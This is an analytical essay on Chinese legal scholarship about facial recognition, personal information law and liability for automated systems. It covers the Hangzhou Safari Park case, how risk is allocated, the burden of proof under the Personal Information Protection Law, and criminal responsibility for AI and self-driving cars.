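Some Chinese scholars start from the benefits of letting data circulate. Ding Xiaodong (2018), in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* ("The dilemma of and way out for private-law protection of personal information"), argues that personal information is social by nature, and that giving everyone a right over it enforceable against everyone else would make ordinary gossip unlawful and isolate people from one another. Ding wants legal protection to depend on what information flows people reasonably expect in a given setting.

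This is a good argument against a general property right in personal information, but it gives the zoo little support, because Guo was not trying to stop his neighbours from talking about him. Ding is as sceptical of consent as Lao is, citing an estimate that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy notices of every website they visit. Ding recommends public regulation of risk and consumer law, which favours the weaker party. Guo had relied on consumer law, but the courts gave it little weight.

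Mei goes further in favour of letting data circulate, and thinks that requiring separate consent for each sensitive use raises costs without giving people much more control. But Mei finds the 2021 statute too weak on facial recognition. Article 26 allows cameras and identification devices in public places where public security requires them, and Mei thinks such a risky technology needs tighter limits.

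None of these critics was responding to Lao. The courts ruled before she wrote, Ding's article is from 2018, and Mei's appeared in the same journal issue as Lao's and does not cite it. Readers therefore have to reconstruct the disagreement from texts that mostly do not address each other's arguments.

A more serious objection is that Lao weighs interests in her own article. She warns judges against turning important rights into interests that they can weigh at will, because this is a kind of social utilitarianism and some interests cannot be calculated. But she also says that the benefits of face recognition are out of proportion to its risks. If judges follow her advice to consider the public interest, they must also weigh the public benefits of data circulation that Ding describes.

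The best way to reconcile these claims is to treat the right as the starting point. Anyone who wants to interfere with it must first show that the purpose is proper and that no milder method would work. Only then may a judge compare gains with harms. Proportionality normally works this way, and it would stop a company from winning merely because its convenience outweighs one customer's unease. But the judge must still weigh gains against harms. If face recognition were the only effective way to find abducted children in a crowd, it would pass the test of necessity, and Lao does not say how large a benefit would then justify the risk.

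### How the law has moved

Most changes since the zoo case have favored Lao's position. The Supreme People's Court's rules on civil cases about facial recognition took effect on 1 August 2021, a few months after the final judgment. Under them, a business cannot rely on a customer's consent if it made that consent a condition of service, unless it needs the facial data to provide the service. Residents who refuse to scan their faces at the gate of their compound can also demand another reasonable way in. Lao had had this kind of dispute with her own property manager. In her 2022 article, she notes that the zoo judgments conflict with these rules and the new statute on three points: the right to be informed, deletion, and the duty to keep data secure.

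The Personal Information Protection Law also requires a processor to assess in writing, before handling sensitive data, whether its purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary. Article 26 allows identification devices in public places only for public security. On its face, this would rule out transport efficiency, the official reason for the 2019 subway plan. But an operator could easily describe the same cameras as a security measure, and Lao has complained that officials can justify anything in the name of security.

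The 2025 measures are more specific. Besides requiring "sufficient necessity", they prohibit making face recognition the only method of verification if another method would serve the same purpose. Anyone who refuses face recognition must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. Hangzhou Safari Park would now have to offer Guo something like an identity card check.

This gives Lao the result she wanted for Guo, but it doesn't fully adopt her reasoning. On her strict reading of necessity, the park should not scan faces at all, because a workable alternative exists. The rule on alternatives seems to let the park keep scanning customers who agree. The measures also exempt research and algorithm training, although Lao had argued that the public pays too little attention to how companies develop the technology.

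Chinese scholars have extended proportionality from private businesses to automated government. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("The rule-of-law risks of digital empowerment in government regulation and responses thereto"), accepts that automation makes regulation faster, more precise and more consistent, but would still require an agency to justify its monitoring equipment publicly. The agency would have to show that the equipment can detect violations, that no milder method, such as an investigation after the fact, would work, and that the public benefit outweighs the loss to individuals.

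Zhang applies similar limits to sharing data after it is collected. Agencies could normally share personal data only to enforce the same statute or pursue the same regulatory aim. Data collected for food safety should not go to the officers who police street vendors, and by the same logic, health code data should not have been used to stop bank customers in Zhengzhou. When one agency needs information from another, it could often send a query and receive an answer without seeing the raw records.

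Zhang proposes that agencies publish a list of their automated decisions and explain why each is necessary. Under the proposal, machines could not order anyone's detention or decide matters that call for discretion. People could refuse a fully automated decision if it affected them seriously enough, for example by stopping them from running their business.

Zhang does not cite Lao, and these are proposals, not descriptions of current practice. They fill a gap in Lao's work, because Lao's test deals mainly with whether anyone should collect the data, while Zhang also asks whether a machine should make the decision. The two differ most over courts. Lao hopes judges will seize on hard cases, whereas Zhang expects courts to defer to agencies on technical questions judges don't understand, and would therefore place most of the controls before a system goes into use.

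## Who should answer for the harm an automated system does?

If a face scanner wrongly turns someone away, its maker can say that it only supplied a tool and that any fault lies with whoever used it. This assumes that technology is neutral, an idea Lao calls misleading and irresponsible in her 2022 article. She complains that this idea keeps a technology's development out of public view. By the time the technology has spread and its risks are obvious, the best moment to intervene has often passed.

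### Is technology neutral?

Lao thinks people misunderstand technology when they call it neutral and compare it to a kitchen knife, which does good or harm depending on who holds it. She takes her own account largely from Brian Arthur, an economist who studies how technologies evolve. Arthur describes a technology as a system that captures natural phenomena and uses them to achieve a purpose. He also thinks technology grows much as a living thing does, organising itself from simple rules and giving rise to more technology. Lao draws on a book by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and Nicholas Davis for the claim that every technology contains values, goals and compromises from the start.

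Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People develop a technology for a purpose, so it cannot be free of values.
2. The developers choose those values and tend to put their own interests first.
3. Other people whom the technology will affect have no part in the design and no chance to state their interests.
4. The result therefore tends to favour the developers and whoever commissioned the work, and can make society more unequal once the technology spreads.

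The buyer of a face scanner usually isn't the person who faces the camera. Knife makers also want a profit and don't consult the people who might be harmed, but they will lose customers if they ignore the cooks who buy their knives. A company that sells scanners to a zoo has to please the zoo, not its visitors. This gives developers a standing reason to neglect the people scanned, and it affects a whole class of products rather than a few bad ones. It doesn't affect all technology, or even all facial recognition, since someone who buys a phone that unlocks with a face is buying it for their own use.

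So the argument shows that many systems are biased and why, but not that no technology is neutral. Lao also endorses Schwab and Davis's claim that all technologies are political, meaning that they carry assumptions and affect who has power. We learn little about facial recognition in particular from this claim if we accept Arthur's definition, under which contracts, symphonies and legal provisions are technologies too.

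Lao needs a much weaker claim, however, to hold developers responsible. A company that could have designed its scanner to delete every image after use, but chose not to, has made a decision that affects other people and can answer for it. Someone who defends technology as neutral by saying that engineers could always redesign a biased system has already conceded that developers make decisions they can answer for.

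Lao uses Arthur's picture of self-generating technology to warn that technology may escape human control. This makes her case harder to defend, because the more technology develops by itself, the less sense it makes to blame its developers for what happens. She could reply that anyone who releases something they cannot control takes on the risk, which would fit her rule for allocating risk.

### The order for allocating risk

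In her conclusion, Lao warns that strong parties must not be allowed to push their risks onto others. She then says that risk should be allocated first according to who created it or helped create it, with each party's share proportionate to its gains. Who can best prevent the harm and what incentives a particular allocation would produce are secondary considerations.

The order matters because a lawyer who began with prevention could reach a very different result. Such a lawyer might conclude that a visitor to the zoo should bear the loss from a data leak, since the visitor could easily have avoided it by staying away. Lao's order makes that conclusion difficult to reach, because the visitor did little to create the risk and gained only a shorter queue.

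An invented example, not Lao's, shows how the rule might work. A sports centre buys face-matching software to admit members and keep out people it has banned. The software wrongly matches a member, Ms Li, to someone on the banned list. The gate stays shut, the receptionist trusts the result, and Ms Li misses a class she has paid for.

Both companies helped create this risk. The developer decided how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and the sports centre decided to let the match control the gate. The centre saves on staff and the developer earns a fee, while Ms Li gains at most a few seconds per visit. The developer can reduce the number of false matches, and the centre can easily tell its receptionist to check a membership card before turning anyone away. If Ms Li bears the loss, neither company has much reason to take these precautions.

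The rule therefore protects Ms Li, but it doesn't determine how the companies should split the cost of compensating her. The developer may have done more to create the risk while the centre gains more from it, and Lao doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

The Personal Information Protection Law starts from a different question, namely who decides why and how to handle the data. The duties of each party in the example depend on this:

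- **The developer** has no duties as a processor if it merely sells the software and never handles members' data. If it runs the matching on the centre's instructions, it must keep the data secure and help the centre comply with the law. If the two companies decide together how and why to use the data, they are jointly and severally liable, so Ms Li could claim the full amount from either.
- **The sports centre** is the processor. It must assess the effects on members before it starts, train its staff, and prevent inaccurate data from harming people. If it hires the developer to run the matching, it must also supervise the developer's work.
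- **Ms Li** has rights rather than duties. She can demand that the centre check and correct its data about her, and can sue if it refuses. In practice she still has to notice the mistake and complain.

From Lao's point of view, this leaves a gap. A developer that sells a badly designed system and has no further involvement may have created most of the risk, yet the data statute hardly covers such a developer. Other laws, such as the rules on defective products, might still apply.

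The statute also departs from Lao's principle when the state benefits. A company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual turnover for a serious breach, but when a state body fails in its duties, Article 68 provides only for orders to correct the problem and disciplinary action against the officials responsible.

### Who has to prove what?

Rules that allocate risk do little for an injured person who cannot prove a case. In the zoo lawsuit, the courts presumed that the park had taken reasonable measures to protect its customers' data, because Guo Bing could not show that the park had stored or used the data improperly. Lao argues that the park should have had to prove that it had secured the data, since the Cybersecurity Law and the national standard already required it to do so.

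Her policy argument is strong, since a customer cannot inspect a zoo's servers. Her claim about the law at the time is more doubtful. A duty to be careful doesn't automatically include a duty to prove in court that one was careful. In *无过错归责原则* ("The principle of no-fault liability"), Jiang Lihua (2022) reads even the later Civil Code as treating the misuse of personal information as an ordinary tort, for which the claimant normally has to prove fault. On that reading, the courts were applying the usual rule, even though it suited the case badly.

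Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law has since changed the rule. If the handling of personal information infringes someone's rights and causes damage, the processor must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. Lao's 2022 article therefore argues for a position that the legislature had already largely adopted.

The first draft of the statute said that a processor that proved it was not at fault "may" have its liability reduced or removed, which seems to have left room to make even a blameless company pay something. According to a report that the National People's Congress published with the statute, the drafters switched to a presumption of fault after requests from several groups, including companies. The final wording is clearer, but in this respect it is probably better for business.

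Article 69 also bases compensation on either the victim's loss or the processor's gain, and lets the court set a figure if both are hard to determine. Basing compensation on the processor's gain fits Lao's idea that whoever benefits should bear the burden. It could matter for Ms Li, whose loss is the price of one class. Article 70 addresses Lao's worry that few people will sue by allowing prosecutors and certain consumer organisations to bring a case when a processor has harmed many people.

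Jiang thinks presuming fault is still too weak and wants processors to be liable even without fault. But claimants would have to prove the infringement, the damage and the causal link under either rule. Someone who gave their phone number to twenty companies may be unable to show which one leaked it.

### The right to an explanation

Article 69 applies once someone has suffered damage, whereas Article 24 of the same statute regulates the automated decision itself. Processors must make such decisions transparent and fair, and may not use them to charge people unreasonably different prices. They must offer either an easy way to refuse personalised marketing or an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

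Ms Li may not qualify for this, though it seems to be exactly what she needs. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using a program to assess someone's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, "etc.", and then decide. A program that only checks whether two faces match doesn't clearly do this. Even if the definition covers it, missing one class may not count as a major effect, and the sports centre could say that its receptionist made the final decision. In *算法透明层次论* ("On the levels of algorithmic transparency"), An Jincheng (2023) complains that Article 24 is too general and leaves key questions unanswered.

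The two articles therefore protect people in different situations. A credit applicant whom a program rejects can use Article 24 without proving damage. Ms Li would do better to rely on Article 69, which would require her to show a loss but not that a machine made the decision.

### When is it a crime?

Lao also points out that the law already punishes some suppliers of technology. She cites the offences of supplying tools designed specifically to break into or illegally control computer systems, and of deliberately making or spreading viruses. Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law also punishes people who provide technical support, such as internet access, server hosting or data storage, to others they know are using information networks to commit crimes. Under the general rules on complicity, a supplier may also be guilty of the crime that the technology helps someone commit.

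These examples support her argument about neutrality less than she suggests. When a technology has both lawful and criminal uses, the supplier's guilt depends on what they knew or intended. Someone who believes technology is neutral could accept this, because the blame falls on the person, not the tool. The offences also wouldn't cover the developer in Ms Li's case, who made a lawful product and was at most careless.

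Self-driving cars raise the question of carelessness more sharply. Lao mentions them only briefly and doesn't say who would be guilty if one killed a pedestrian, or whether an AI system could bear criminal responsibility. She may have dealt with both questions elsewhere, so it would be wrong to treat her silence in this article as a position.

Other Chinese criminal lawyers disagree about how far existing law can hold manufacturers responsible. Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* ("On the criminal responsibility of producers of self-driving cars"), regards the car as a product, not a criminal, and thinks existing offences rarely fit a crash that happens while the car is driving itself. Pi proposes a new system in which producers would remain responsible for safety after the car is on the road, and would commit a crime if they refused to carry out their safety duties and the circumstances were serious.

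Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* ("Criminal attribution for traffic accidents caused by self-driving cars"), thinks the ordinary law of negligence can already be applied to a manufacturer whose design was defective. Negligence doesn't require the manufacturer to foresee exactly how an accident would happen, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody can see how its algorithm reaches its decisions. The person using the car is normally entitled to trust it.

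Wei's article also raises a problem for Lao's permissive treatment of these cars, which assumes that they do not put any group at an unfair disadvantage. Wei thinks their algorithms may discriminate, and that the law should in principle keep the cars off the road until manufacturers have completely eliminated the discrimination. If the cars do discriminate, they fail one of Lao's conditions.

Scholars also debate whether to hold the AI system itself responsible. Ye Liangfang rejects this in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is artificial intelligence a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"). One of Ye's reasons, that AI is capable only within single fields, is weaker now that general-purpose models do skilled work in many. Ye also argues, independently of that claim, that a machine that cannot feel the pleasure of crime or the pain of punishment is not suitable for punishment.

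Wu Yisen (2025) proposes a middle course in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("The behavioral subject theory approach to liability attribution for AI-related crimes"). The law could recognise that an AI system performed an act without holding it criminally responsible, then use the rules on participation in crime to work out which people are to blame. This seems compatible with Lao's warning against shifting risk, as long as companies cannot use the machine's "act" to excuse their own.

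### Before or after the harm?

In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Criminal law's approach to evaluating AI from the perspective of criminal compliance"), Yu Chong argues that criminal law should judge developers' conduct and help prevent harm as well as punish it. Lao also wants the public's interests considered while a technology is still in development, and her tests of purpose and necessity apply before anyone collects data.

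Shen Weiwei prefers to rely on accountability after harm occurs, pointing out that disclosing an algorithm often fails to prevent it. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used software, went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. Disclosure also cannot prove that an official applied the published rule in a particular case. A breath test for alcohol may give a wrong result because the sensor is old or a police officer has taken a bribe, regardless of the code. After an accident, it is usually easier to establish what people did and what harm followed.

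Shen and Lao disagree less than it seems, because Shen argues against the disclosure of algorithms, not against every duty that applies in advance. These examples give no reason not to require a zoo to secure its data or to ask whether it needs fingerprints. Shen and Lao also agree that lawyers should look at how a technology changes the distribution of power. Shen takes this from Balkin, who argued that the law should focus on how people use robots rather than on the robots' technical nature. Shen also doesn't let a company escape liability on the grounds that its algorithm is hard to understand.

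Liability can also encourage care before any harm occurs. Shen gives the example of American software for protecting children online, which improved after Congress passed a law on children's privacy and courts began to enforce it. Article 69 should work similarly, since a company that has assessed its risks and kept records can more easily prove that it was not at fault.

Lao has the better case when money cannot repair the harm. Compensation can pay for Ms Li's class, but it cannot undo a leak of facial data. Holding someone accountable afterwards also requires the victim to discover the harm, and many people whom an algorithm sorts into a worse category never do.

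An replies to Shen that openness has value even when nobody can win a lawsuit. After the Chinese press reported that the delivery company Meituan's algorithm set delivery times so tight that they endangered road safety, the company published information about the algorithm and changed it. An thinks a legal claim would have been difficult. An also disputes Shen's view that machine learning is largely impossible to explain. Some models are simple enough to follow, and for others an engineer can change one detail of, say, a credit application and see whether the result changes. Such tests only approximate what a complex model is doing, but they may give the applicant enough information to challenge the decision.

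Even An would not force companies to publish their source code, because most people cannot read it and the market already rewards some companies for openness. An wants transparency to provide something closer to what Ms Li would ask for at the gate, which is a reason for the refusal that she can understand and dispute.
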